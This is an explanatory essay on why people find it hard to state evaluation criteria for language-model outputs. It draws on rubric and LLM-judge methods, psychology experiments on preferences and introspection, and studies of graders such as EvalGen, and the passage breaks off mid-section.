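# Why people find it hard to state evaluation criteria for AI outputs

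## What an evaluation criterion is and what can change in a judgement

A large language model is a program that generates text in response to a prompt. People who build, buy or study one have to decide whether its outputs are good, and an evaluation criterion is a stated quality they use to decide. For example, a criterion for a reply to a customer who wants a refund could be "gives the refund date". People often find it hard to state their criteria before they have seen any outputs. Some also revise their criteria while they grade. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) named this change criteria drift.

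The difficulty of stating criteria matters because developers train models on human judgements of which answers are acceptable, and buyers consult leaderboards that rank models by public votes. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) point out in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* that if evaluators' standards rise, a stable product looks as if it is getting worse, and that labels from different periods reflect different standards. To tell whether the product or the judge has changed, we need some account of what goes into a judgement.

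### How people and programs judge outputs

The most direct way to evaluate AI outputs is to have people read them and give verdicts. In an absolute verdict, such as "bad" or "7 out of 10", the judge measures one output against a standard they have in mind. In a relative verdict, the judge only picks the better of two outputs. Some systems collect both. On Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models, visitors can vote for either answer, a tie, or "both are bad". A vote for "both are bad" is an absolute verdict because the visitor holds that neither answer is good enough.

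Having people read outputs is slow and expensive, so developers automate much of the checking. A code check is a short program that tests an output for one property, such as whether a reply contains a date. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, lists speed, low cost and reproducibility as strengths of code checks, and brittleness as a weakness. For example, a check that searches for a date in the form "14 March" will fail a reply that promises the money "by Friday".

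For qualities that are hard to put into code, such as tone, developers use an LLM judge, a language model prompted to score or compare a model's outputs. The prompt usually contains a rubric, a written set of criteria that are sometimes weighted. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists four properties of a rubric: its criteria are explicit, they are clearly structured, they divide quality into separate units, and different evaluators can check each unit and reach the same result. Rubrics differ in how finely they divide a judgement. A holistic rubric yields one overall judgement, an analytic rubric yields a score for each dimension, such as empathy, and an atomic rubric consists of yes-or-no statements.

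A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, used to compare models, though some writers call any single evaluation a benchmark. *LifeSearch* (2026), for example, tests how well AI systems research questions from everyday life and work. Annotators have given each criterion for a task a weight, and an LLM judge marks each one as pass or fail. The task score is the total weight of the passed criteria divided by the total weight of all the criteria. The benchmark score is the unweighted average of the task scores, so a task with twenty criteria counts the same as a task with five.

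All of these methods depend on somebody's idea of "good", but they differ in how early and how openly that person has to state it. Someone who clicks a thumbs-up button doesn't have to state it at all. A programmer who writes a check has to name the property it tests for, and the author of a benchmark has to settle the criteria before most of the models it will be used to test have been built. Criteria that people write before seeing any output are called a priori, and those they write after seeing some are called a posteriori.

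*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) advises evaluators to define precisely and in advance what they are measuring. The network brings together government evaluators from nine countries and the European Union. The guidance also accepts that evaluators may need to refine rubrics for open-ended tasks after seeing early outputs, and asks them to record what they changed, why, and how the changes affected the results.

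### A weighted sum and a threshold

A simple model of judgement makes it easier to identify what changed when a verdict changes. Suppose a customer complains that a refund has not arrived, and a company has two candidate replies. Reply A is long. It apologises, acknowledges the customer's frustration and confirms that the refund is on its way, but gives no date. Reply B says in two brisk sentences that the money will arrive on 14 March if the customer first fills in a form and sends a photograph of the receipt. A judge scores both replies from 0 to 10 on empathy and efficiency, for now taking efficiency to mean using few words. Reply A gets 8 for empathy and 4 for efficiency, and Reply B gets 3 and 9.

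The judge then combines the scores. Write s₁ to s_K for a reply's scores on K criteria and w₁ to w_K for the weights, meaning how much each criterion counts against the others. The weights add up to 1. The overall score is

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_K s_K

and the judge accepts the reply if S reaches an acceptance threshold r. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*, define a rubric score by the same sum, with each s equal to 1 if the output meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. With a weight of 0.6 on empathy and 0.4 on efficiency, reply A scores 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 4 = 6.4, and reply B scores 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 9 = 5.4. At a threshold of 6 the judge accepts A and rejects B.

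The weighted sum assumes that strength on one criterion can make up for weakness on another, which some judges would not accept. Anthropic distinguishes weighted scoring, where the combined score must reach a threshold, from binary scoring, where an output must pass every test. A judge who wanted at least 5 on each criterion would reject both replies, A for its length and B for its coldness. The weighted sum is still a useful starting point, even if people don't do this arithmetic in their heads, because each of its parts can change separately.

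### What can differ between two judgements

Each row below the first changes one thing in the original judgement and leaves the rest alone.

| Change | Reply A | Reply B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (weights 0.6/0.4, threshold 6) | 6.4 | 5.4 | Accept A, reject B |
| Weights become 0.4/0.6 | 5.6 | 6.6 | Accept B, reject A |
| Threshold rises to 7 | 6.4 | 5.4 | Reject both; A still ahead |
| "Names the refund date" joins the criteria | 5.1 | 6.3 | Accept B, reject A |
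| "Efficiency" comes to mean few steps to a solution | 8.0 | 3.8 | Accept A, reject B |
| On another day the judge gives A 6 for empathy | 5.2 | 5.4 | Reject both; B ahead |

The weights matter here because each reply is strong where the other is weak. At equal weights both score 6, so giving even slightly more weight to empathy or efficiency determines which scores higher. Yang and colleagues report that equal weights are common in rubric scoring and show how they can mislead. In one of their cases, a wrong answer about the capital of France outscores the right one because it includes a heading and a friendly closing. Researchers can also estimate weights without asking anyone to state them. The 2025 study *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* first adjusted a language model's scores for scientific ideas on several dimensions to match human scores, then used regression to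 find the weights that best reproduced people's overall ratings.

A higher threshold makes the judge harder to satisfy but doesn't change which reply ranks first. In Chen, Zheng and Zhu's model of a Chatbot Arena vote, a voter rejects both answers when even the better one falls below the threshold. They add that a voter who reads more closely, and so notices more flaws, will also reject more often. An absolute verdict can't show whether the threshold rose or the judge scored more strictly. If the judge of the refund replies scored every criterion one point lower, A's total would fall from 6.4 to 5.4 and A would fail a threshold of 6. A would also fail if its total stayed at 6.4 and the threshold rose to 7.

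In the fourth row, the new criterion has a weight of 0.2, and the old weights shrink proportionally, to 0.48 and 0.32. B scores 10 on the new criterion because it names a date, and A scores 0. This reverses the order, although the judge's views on empathy and length have not changed.

In the fifth row, the written rubric is unchanged, but the judge now interprets "efficiency" as the number of steps between the customer and the money. B requires a form and a photograph, so its efficiency score drops from 9 to 5, while A rises from 4 to 8 because it requires nothing from the customer. A now beats B on both criteria, so no choice of weights could put B first. Someone who compared the two written rubrics would find them identical and might blame carelessness for the new scores.

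Health researchers have dealt with a similar problem for decades, because patients rate their quality of life before and after an illness that may change what they mean by the term. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (Vanier, Oort and colleagues, 2021) reviews a well-known division of such changes into recalibration, reprioritization and reconceptualization. Recalibration is a change in the internal standard. For example, a patient who rated chronic back pain 5 out of 10 may rate the same pain 3 after suffering renal colic. Reprioritization is a change in weights, as when relationships come to matter more than physical functioning after a disabling car crash. Reconceptualization is a change in what the concept covers. The last two may be hard to separate in practice. *Response shifting*, a review of 14 qualitative studies in health, found that they commonly occurred together.

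Vanier and colleagues distinguish all of these from measurement error, which is random. The last row of the table gives an example of this randomness, or inconsistency, in which a person's repeated judgements of the same output vary in no particular direction. The judge gives A's empathy 6 today and might give it 9 next week. Some criteria probably produce more inconsistency than others. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) argues that tone and helpfulness are inherently harder to judge reliably than format or length, which would make the empathy score the less reliable of the two. Researchers cannot tell from a single pair of judgements whether a difference is inconsistency or a real shift, so they need several repeats.

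Sometimes a judgement changes because the judge learns something about the output, while the criteria stay the same. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, a 2026 study of eight people's 182 conversations with language models over two weeks, found that some participants changed their ratings after running the code or cooking the recipe that a model had given them. A customer-service manager who discovers that no refund ever arrives on the promised date will also mark B down, with good reason.

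Overall judgements can also shift because different people are judging. Suppose that in January seven out of ten judges give empathy a weight of 0.6 and the other three give efficiency a weight of 0.6, and that by June a different group of judges has reversed those proportions. Support for A falls from 70% to 30%, though no individual has changed their mind. Chen, Zheng and Zhu raise this possibility for Chatbot Arena, where early visitors might have been enthusiasts and later ones sceptics. Only data that follow the same person over time can rule it out. Agreement between judges can also mislead. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators of chatbot answers had different personal thresholds for what was good enough, and they gave different explanations for their scores even when the scores were unanimous.

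A judge's preference between two replies can help show what changed in the judgement. If the judge repeatedly prefers A in January and B in June, a higher threshold cannot be the cause, because the threshold does not affect which reply is preferred. The judge has changed the set of criteria, the weights or how a criterion is interpreted, or has learned something about the replies. A stable preference is weaker evidence that none of these changed. A judge could cut the weight on empathy from 0.9 to 0.51 and still prefer A, accept it and reject B. Detecting that change would take finer scores, or more pairs of replies with different strengths.

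### Three claims about people who cannot say what they want

Someone may fail to write down good criteria for a refund reply for at least three reasons, which writers on the subject often don't distinguish. The person may have criteria but be unable to put them into words. The person may not have settled criteria yet. Or the person may have settled criteria that vary with the situation, so no single list is right. Someone in any of these situations could say "I'll know it when I see it", so asking people about their criteria does little to show which explanation is correct.

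If people have criteria that they cannot express, their verdicts should be steadier than their explanations. If a manager judges the same fifty replies twice, with a gap long enough for her to forget her first verdicts, the two sets of verdicts should largely agree. Weights that a researcher estimates from those verdicts should also predict her verdicts on new replies, and do so better than a rubric she writes herself. She might list politeness and brevity, for example, but in practice favour replies in which the company admits fault.

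If a manager has no settled criteria, her verdicts should be inconsistent. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) distinguish two forms of this inconsistency in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, a paper about the human feedback that developers use to train models. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no preference and answers only because the task requires it. A constructed preference is one that a person forms on the spot from whatever considerations stand out. Low agreement when someone judges the same item again suggests a non-attitude, while a verdict that changes when only the wording changes suggests a constructed preference. They say the two overlap heavily. If the manager's criteria are just not settled yet, as the claim has it, the inconsistency should also shrink with practice. If she is as inconsistent on her five-hundredth reply as on her fifth, her criteria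 are not settling.

If the manager's criteria vary with the situation, her choices should change back when the situation does. Suppose she gives empathy a weight of 0.6 when a customer is furious, and efficiency a weight of 0.6 when a customer makes a routine enquiry. She should then choose A for the furious customer, B for the routine one, and A again when the furious customer returns. Her verdicts should be stable within each situation. Criteria drift would also move her from A to B, but she would not go back to A merely because the customer was angry again. An observer who saw only the first switch could not tell the two explanations apart.

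Consistency checks miss cases where people read a criterion differently but each apply their own reading consistently, as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable, and all three can pass every repeat test. Detecting these differences requires interviews, statistical comparison between groups, or outputs that people would judge differently depending on their reading, such as a very short reply that sends the customer through five steps.

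Each claim may be true of different criteria held by the same person. A manager might be sure that a reply must name the date, unable to explain what makes an apology sound sincere, and undecided about jokes. These cases need different remedies. Criteria she cannot express can be worked out from her verdicts, and criteria that depend on the customer's mood need a rubric with conditions. Where she is undecided, a rubric written today would not reflect a settled view.

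## Psychology experiments and studies of markers from before language models

For decades before language models existed, psychologists and economists studied how well people can say what they want. Their experiments bear on all three explanations for a poor list of criteria: the person's standards may be hidden, unsettled or dependent on the situation. The participants mostly judged things like stockings, jam, bets and second-hand dictionaries, so the results may not hold for generated text. Teachers who mark essays and people who label web pages do work closer to grading a model's outputs.

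### The reasons people give

If people can't express their criteria, the reasons they give won't reliably show what determines their judgements. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) used a series of small experiments to compare the reasons people gave for their judgements with the actual causes. In one, interviewers asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality, and why. People preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, but nobody gave position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied its influence when asked directly.

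Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain a judgement by working out what would plausibly cause it, not by looking inward and finding the actual cause. Position is not a plausible reason for thinking that stockings are well made, so nobody offers it.

By the same logic, people should credit plausible features that had no effect. To test this, the researchers had 152 students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some students read a version without the description of the baby's messy crib. Removing the description had no detectable effect on how moving the students found the passage, but 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the impact. Students who had not read it predicted a similar effect, which suggests that both groups relied on a shared theory of what makes fiction moving. Similarly, someone who says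 a refund reply failed because it was too long may be reporting a theory about bad replies rather than what affected their judgment.

Another of the experiments bears on any rubric that splits quality into separate scores. Students watched an interview with a teacher who behaved warmly in one version and coldly in the other. His appearance, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both, but most students who saw the warm version found them attractive, and most who saw the cold version found them irritating. The second group insisted that these traits had lowered their opinion of him, when in fact they found the traits irritating because they disliked him. A weighted sum of scores relies on the judge scoring each criterion first and reaching an overall view afterwards, but a judge who dislikes a reply as a whole may give it a lower score for empathy as a result.

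People may also fail to notice that their views have changed. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Bem and McConnell in which students wrote essays against their own opinions. Students who believed they had freely chosen to write the essay moved towards the position they had argued. When the experimenters asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion as their old one, while students in a control group remembered correctly. If graders are like these students, asking them whether their criteria have changed will miss some changes. Comparing their verdicts or written rubrics over time would be safer.

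Nisbett and Wilson expect people to report their reasons accurately when the real influence is noticeable and is also a plausible cause. A manager who rejects a reply because it promises the wrong date will probably say so, but her explanation of why an apology sounds insincere deserves less trust. Nisbett and Wilson also admit that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though they say their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports.

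Critics have disputed both the evidence and its interpretation. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that the review of earlier research was selective, and that the new experiments do not hold up once one considers demand characteristics, the cues participants get about what answer the experimenter expects. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the stocking experiment are wrong about what introspection is supposed to reveal.

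A more important limit of the stocking experiment for evaluation criteria is that the pairs were identical, so nobody could have had a hidden criterion that picked out the better one. The experiment shows that people can give reasons that played no part in a choice, but not that they have stable standards they can't put into words. To show that, the researchers would have needed to find that people's repeated verdicts were more consistent than their reasons.

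Ericsson and Simon argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that the reliability of a report depends on how researchers obtain it. People who think aloud during a task can report what they are attending to at that moment. People who explain themselves afterwards may have forgotten what they were thinking and infer it instead. The stocking interviewers asked for explanations after the choice, and graders who fill in a comment box below the score are also explaining a choice they have already made. On this view, recording what graders say as they read would give better evidence of their criteria, though it would still miss thoughts they never attended to.

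Asking people for reasons can also change their judgement. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, compared 49 students' preferences for strawberry jams with experts' ratings. Students who analysed why they felt as they did agreed less with the experts than students who did not. Neuroscience Marketing's *Paralysis of Analysis*, which summarises a retelling in Jonah Lehrer's book *How We Decide*, gives a correlation of 0.55 between the experts' ratings and those of people who only tasted and rated the jams. In Wilson and Schooler's second study, 243 students considered college courses. Analysing their reasons moved students' choices away from expert opinion, and so did rating every attribute of every course.

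The two exercises seem to do harm in different ways. According to *Thinking Too Much*, analysing reasons can draw people's attention to poor criteria, which they then use to choose. Evaluating many attributes makes judgements more moderate, so people distinguish less between the options. People evaluating AI outputs do similar exercises. A manager who writes a rubric has to analyse her reasons, and an annotator who scores each reply on twelve dimensions evaluates many attributes.

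The jam result depends on treating the experts as right, and the students who gave reasons could simply have formed a different taste. In a follow-up, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) accept that changing an attitude after reflection is not harmful in itself and might even leave it better informed, but they argue that the change can have bad consequences. How far the jam result applies to generated text probably depends on the criterion. Few people have words for what makes a jam good, and the same may be true of tone. But a missing refund date is easy to name, and a manager who stops to list her reasons is more likely to notice it.

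### Preferences that depend on the question

A person with settled preferences should express the same ones however the question is put. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, tested this with pairs of bets. One pair had a safe bet, with a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and a long shot, with a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The bets are worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. In the first experiment, 173 male students chose which bet they would rather play in each of six such pairs. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each one.

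Someone who prefers the safe bet should ask a higher price for it. However, 127 of the 173 students (73%) set a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. The opposite reversal was rare, and 83% of the students never made it. The students were not indifferent between the bets, because when they rated the strength of each preference from 1 to 4, the average was as high for the choices they later reversed as for the others.

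Lichtenstein and Slovic used a small model to check whether random inconsistency could explain the reversals. Suppose that a person truly prefers the safe bet with probability p, and that this preference governs choices and prices alike. People then report the opposite of their true preference with probability r when choosing and s when pricing. There are two ways to choose the safe bet but price the long shot higher. The person may prefer the safe bet and slip when pricing, or prefer the long shot and slip when choosing. The probability of this pattern is

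p(1 − r)s + (1 − p)r(1 − s)

The other three combinations of choice and price have similar formulas, and p(1 − p) can be calculated from all four. This product can't exceed 0.25, its value when p is one half. The values calculated from the three experiments were 0.295, 0.315 and 0.270, which no value of p could produce. Even with p at one half, the closest the model can come, it predicts equally many reversals in each direction. In the first experiment, 42.5% of the answers were reversals in favour of the long shot and 3.1% in favour of the safe bet, a difference that inconsistency alone could not produce.

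The effect persisted even with real money and careful instruction. In the third experiment, 14 men played the bets on a roulette wheel for winnings of up to $8. They answered each question three times, and before the last round the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers. Six still reversed every time they could, and another five did so sometimes. The experimenter then tried to talk these 11 into changing their answers. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three did so only after he showed how he could sell them the long shot at their own price, swap it for the safe bet they preferred, buy that back for less, and repeat until they had nothing left. Two refused to change anything and said that their answers reflected how they felt.

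The researchers attribute this to people thinking differently when they choose and when they set a price. To price an attractive bet, people start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, usually by too little. A choice between two bets offers no such starting point, so the odds have more influence. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic concludes from this and later work that constructed preferences are common. He illustrates this with an old joke about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. Slovic thinks the evidence best fits the third umpire's view.

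If people price a bet by starting from the prize, reversals should be less common when the prize is not money. Slovic reports that with prizes such as a dinner for two or a week's cinema pass, the rate of reversals fell from 41% to 24%. Nobody puts a price on a customer-service reply, so part of the original effect probably doesn't occur when people judge one, but more than half of the effect remained with the non-monetary prizes.

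Another effect that Slovic reviews seems more likely to carry over. In one problem, people compared two road-safety programmes, one of which would save more lives but cost more per life saved. When asked to choose, 67% picked the one that would save more lives. Other groups saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled in the value that would make the two programmes equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4% would have chosen the programme that saved more lives. When choosing, people seem to favour the option that is better on the quality they consider most important, because that is easy to justify, whereas filling in a number makes them weigh one quality against another.

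Slovic counts rating scales among the methods of the second kind. Someone who picks the better of two refund replies might therefore rely mostly on the criterion that seems most important, such as empathy, while someone who scores each reply might weigh empathy and efficiency more evenly. If so, the weights a researcher infers from pairwise votes will differ from those inferred from ratings, even for the same person. Nobody in these experiments judged text, so experiments that compare rating with ranking of model outputs are a better test.

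Economists resisted the idea that people lack stable preferences. In 1979, David Grether and Charles Plott designed experiments around thirteen possible objections, including the suspicion that participants behave oddly when the experimenters are psychologists. They paid people according to their answers, allowed them to say that they were indifferent, and had economists run the sessions, but preference reversals persisted. Plott later proposed that people do have stable preferences but have to discover them, so their first answers in an unfamiliar task are impulsive and become consistent with practice and feedback. Slovic reports some support for this view from two groups of economists, who finally eliminated the reversals in experimental markets where people repeated the task, saw the results and paid heavily for being inconsistent.

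People who grade AI outputs rarely work under such conditions. They get plenty of repetition, but usually nobody tells them when a verdict was wrong, and they face no consequences for being inconsistent. So even Plott's view gives little reason to expect that a manager will discover what she wants just by grading five hundred replies. She might learn faster if she could see which replies led customers to write in again.

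Both views are consistent with verdicts becoming steadier with practice. But if the manager is discovering criteria she already had, she should reach the same ones whichever replies she grades first, whereas if she is constructing them, the early replies could affect which criteria she ends up with. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning graders to start with different sets of outputs, then giving everyone the same long series and checking whether the groups' criteria converge.

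The disagreement affects how to write a rubric. Slovic quotes a proposal he made with Gregory and Lichtenstein that designers of surveys asking people to put a value on the environment should act "not as archaeologists, carefully uncovering what is there, but as architects". Someone writing a rubric as an archaeologist would try to keep the questions from influencing the answers, while an architect would accept some influence and make the process open and systematic, for example by working through each quality and the trade-offs between them.

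### Judging options alone and side by side

In the bet experiments, people chose between bets in pairs but priced them one at a time, so both the form of the answer and the way the options appeared changed. One participant said that his assessment of the long shot changed because he was no longer comparing it with anything. *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (Hsee, 1996) isolated the effect of seeing options together or alone. Hsee asked 116 students to imagine that they were studying music and wanted a second-hand music dictionary for between $10 and $50. Dictionary A had 10,000 entries and was like new. Dictionary B had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Some students saw both dictionaries and stated how much they would pay for each, while the rest saw and priced only one.

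Students who saw both dictionaries offered more for B, the larger one with the torn cover. But those who saw only A offered more on average than those who saw only B. Hsee argues that some attributes are hard to judge in isolation. Few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but everyone knows that a torn cover is bad. Students who saw one dictionary therefore relied mainly on the condition of its cover. Those who saw both could tell that A had only half as many entries, so they took the number of entries into account.

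The difference between the two ways of judging was highly statistically significant, but the preference for A among students who saw one dictionary was not significant on its own. Each of those students priced only one dictionary, so the result also concerns group averages and does not show any individual changing their mind. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) describes a second study, which gave a clearer result for separate judgements. Students set salaries for two programmers, one with good grades who had written 10 programs in a particular language, and one with lower grades who had written 70. Students who judged both candidates offered an average of $33,200 to the experienced one and $31,200 to the one with good grades. Students who judged only one candidate offered an average of $26,800 to the experienced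 one and $32,700 to the one with good grades. The students knew what their university's grades meant but had little idea whether 10 or 70 programs was a lot.

If the explanation is right, telling people what counts as a good value should remove the reversal. Hsee tested this with 202 students and two CD players. One player held 5 discs and had 0.003% distortion, and the other held 20 discs and had 0.01%. All the students learned that less distortion means better sound. Half of them also learned that distortion in players on the market ranges from 0.002% to 0.012%. The table shows the average price students were willing to pay.

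| What students knew about distortion | How they judged | Low distortion, 5 discs | Higher distortion, 20 discs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower is better | Together | $228 | $204 |
| Lower is better | Separately | $212 | $256 |
| Lower is better, plus the market range | Together | $222 | $186 |
| Lower is better, plus the market range | Separately | $222 | $177 |

Students who judged one player at a time paid more for the one that held 20 discs when they weren't told the range of distortion figures. When one added sentence gave the range, they could use the distortion figure and paid more for the player with better sound, as did students who saw both players.

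Hsee and colleagues tested the effect of such information in more detail. They asked 294 students to rate a university applicant's potential from 0 to 10 based on an unfamiliar exam. Students who knew only that higher scores were better gave almost the same rating to an applicant with 1,100 points (5.1) as to one with 1,400 (5.8). Students who knew that the average was 1,250 mainly distinguished applicants below it (4.6 for 1,100 points and 4.7 for 1,200) from those above it (6.4 for 1,300 and 6.8 for 1,400). Those who knew that scores ran from 1,100 to 1,400 used much more of the scale, with average ratings from 3.0 to 8.3.

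This suggests how grading could change a person's verdicts without changing what they value. A manager reading her first refund reply may not know whether 120 words is long for one. If she therefore gives every reply about 5 out of 10 for length, length will not affect which reply scores highest overall, whatever weight she gives it. After fifty replies she knows the range of lengths, and her scores spread out. Length now helps determine which reply scores highest, so she may seem to have increased its weight when she has only learned to use the scale.

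Hsee and colleagues treat separate and joint evaluation as the ends of a continuum, because people who judge options one after another remember the earlier ones. Grading a series of outputs should therefore begin close to separate evaluation and move towards joint evaluation. Adaptation-level theory, an older idea, also holds that people judge things against what they have already met. Showing graders examples of good and bad outputs at the start would give them some basis for comparison sooner, as the market range did for the CD players. This part of the research should carry over well to generated text, because it depends on what people know about an attribute rather than on money or consumer goods. Researchers would still need to test how large the effect is for text.

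An experiment in Hsee (1998) suggests that people can judge options better when they see them together. People who saw only one set of dishes valued a set of 24 intact dishes more highly than a set with 31 intact dishes, including the same 24, and a few broken ones. The second set is better, since the owner can throw the broken dishes away, and people recognised this when they saw both sets. Similarly, a grader who sees one reply at a time might mark down a complete answer for one clumsy sentence and give a higher score to a polished answer that leaves out half the information.

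But comparison can also mislead. Conversable Economist's *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A* (2018) summarises the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's argument that judging options jointly provides more context but is not automatically more meaningful. In one of his examples, people reported more satisfaction from giving to a cause that helped dolphins when they considered two charitable causes separately. When they saw both, they reported more satisfaction from giving to the one that helped people, and it is not obvious which response is the true one.

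The right method for grading refund replies depends partly on who will read them. A customer sees only one reply, so graders who prefer reply B because it is forty words shorter than A may be rewarding a difference that no customer would notice. Graders who have seen hundreds of replies may also care about varied wording, which doesn't matter to someone who reads only one. People who have seen few replies and judge each one separately would be closer to the customer's experience, but they would also be worse at noticing when important information is missing.

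### A third option that changes the choice between two

People's criteria can also appear to vary with the situation because the set of options changes. In *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (1982), Huber, Payne and Puto showed that adding an inferior option, or decoy, to a pair can increase the share of people who choose one of the original two. The decoy is no better than that option in any respect and worse in at least one, but it is better than the other original option in at least one respect.

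Of the two refund replies, A scores 8 for empathy and 4 for efficiency, and B scores 3 and 9. Suppose people also see a reply C, which scores 3 for empathy and 7 for efficiency. B is as good as C on empathy and better on efficiency, so nobody has a reason to choose C over B. A is better than C on empathy but worse on efficiency. If the decoy effect holds, more people will choose B when they see all three replies than when they see only A and B. Fixed criteria and weights can't explain that, because adding C doesn't change the total for A or B. The result violates regularity, the condition that adding an option can't make people more likely to choose an existing one.

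A manager whose criteria depend on the customer's mood is also responding to the situation, but she has a good reason to, whereas C gives no information about what the customer needs. If graders saw C and moved towards B, a researcher who inferred their weights from that choice would wrongly conclude that they had come to value efficiency more.

However, the effect may have little influence on how people judge text. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, found that it appears when each attribute is a number, as with a toaster oven that scores 7.2 for durability and 5.5 for ease of cleaning. It typically does not appear when people taste a drink or see the quality of a hotel room in a photograph. They question whether the effect has much practical importance.

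Reading three refund replies is similar to tasting three drinks. The replies do not come with scores for empathy and efficiency, so the reader may not notice that B is at least as good as C in every respect. The effect is a more realistic concern when a developer compares versions of a model by their scores. A weak third version could then make one of the other two look better.

### Teachers and data labellers

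Most people in these experiments were students making judgements of little consequence. Teachers have more practice and more at stake, and many have to publish their criteria before they see any work. *Indeterminacy in the Use of Preset Criteria for Assessment and Grading* (Sadler, 2009) examines why setting criteria in advance is difficult even for experienced university markers, and contrasts analytic grading with holistic grading.

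Judging an essay as a whole and marking it against a list of criteria can give different results. A marker may find an essay outstanding overall but average on the listed criteria, or the reverse. Markers also notice qualities that clearly matter to a particular piece of work but aren't on the list. Adding every such quality would make the list unmanageable, and the criteria would overlap, so a student could lose marks several times for a single weakness.

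Sadler argues from the practice of marking and does not measure how often these problems occur. But his argument applies to generated text with little adjustment, because essays and long model outputs are both open-ended writing that can succeed or fail in ways nobody foresaw. It also suggests that the difficulty lies partly in the task, since even a marker who understood her own standards perfectly could not list in advance every quality that might matter in an essay she has not read. None of the three explanations of a poor list of criteria covers this difficulty.

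Some marking tools are designed for teachers to revise their rubrics. *Gradescope* (Singh et al., 2017) describes a system for marking handwritten work online in which a teacher can build the rubric while marking, adding an item when a new kind of mistake turns up. If she later changes an item's points, the system updates the marks of every student she has already applied it to, so students marked early and late lose the same number of points for the same mistake.

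A teacher can revise a rubric without changing her standards. Suppose the fortieth student makes an arithmetic error that no one else has made, and the teacher adds a two-point deduction for it. She might always have thought such an error deserved that deduction, but not have expected anyone to make it. If she instead decides after forty papers to deduct one point rather than three for a missing unit, she has changed a weight. The software handles a changed weight automatically, but after adding a deduction she may have to check earlier papers in case she overlooked the same error.

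*Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning* (Kulesza et al., 2014) studied a similar problem among people who label data to train computer programs. Labellers sort items such as web pages into categories, and the program learns to imitate their decisions. A labeller's idea of a category can change during the work, which the paper calls concept evolution. For example, someone labelling pages about gardening may accept a page about garden furniture early on, then see several furniture shops' pages and decide that furniture doesn't count. Unless she goes back and changes the earlier label, the program will learn from contradictory labels.

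The researchers built a tool that let people group similar items within a category, set doubtful items aside, and later change their decision about a whole group. In a controlled comparison, people labelled more consistently with this tool than with ordinary labelling. They did not need to write a complete definition first. A labeller could group all the garden-furniture pages and decide how to label them once she had seen enough of them.

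Of the effects in these studies, concept evolution is the closest to criteria drift, because the change happens while people are judging real documents and comes from the documents themselves. The main difference is that a labeller only decides whether a page belongs to a category, and has difficulty mostly with borderline cases. A person grading a refund reply also has to decide how good it is, and may have to weigh a warm apology against a missing date. Grouping similar replies could help the grader treat the same fault consistently, but she would still have to decide how much it matters.

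## Observing people as they grade model outputs

Researchers have since watched people judge a language model's outputs. In one study the participants thought aloud, which Ericsson and Simon would trust more than explanations given afterwards. Each study had only three to twenty participants, but this method lets researchers observe a criterion as it changes.

### The EvalGen study

Shankar and colleagues came across criteria drift while testing EvalGen, a program that helps developers write automatic checks for the outputs of a prompt. GPT-4 first suggests pass-or-fail criteria based on the prompt. The developer edits these, and GPT-4 then writes several checks for each criterion, either as code or as instructions for an LLM judge. While the checks run, the developer grades outputs one at a time with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. EvalGen keeps the check for each criterion that agrees best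 with the grades, then shows how closely the selected checks match them.

The researchers recruited nine people through a Twitter post addressed to anyone interested in the problem of "who validates the validators". All nine had built software on language models for a company or product. They were asked to develop checks for a prompt that extracted entities, such as people and companies, from 100 tweets. The prompt told GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, to name up to three well-known entities in each tweet, describe each in a sentence, and not extract hashtags as entities. Three participants changed the prompt, and one of them switched to classifying the sentiment of the tweets. Participants used the program for up to 40 minutes while thinking aloud, and the researchers then interviewed them for ten minutes.

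Six participants asked EvalGen for suggested criteria straight away, and one wrote a criterion before asking. The other two graded five to ten outputs first. But participants generally began by looking over the table of all 100 outputs, so the study has no clear example of someone writing criteria before seeing any outputs.

### Adding criteria and rereading them

Shankar and colleagues found that grading led five participants to each change their criteria in two ways. The participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new type of bad output, and they reinterpreted existing criteria to fit what the model was producing.

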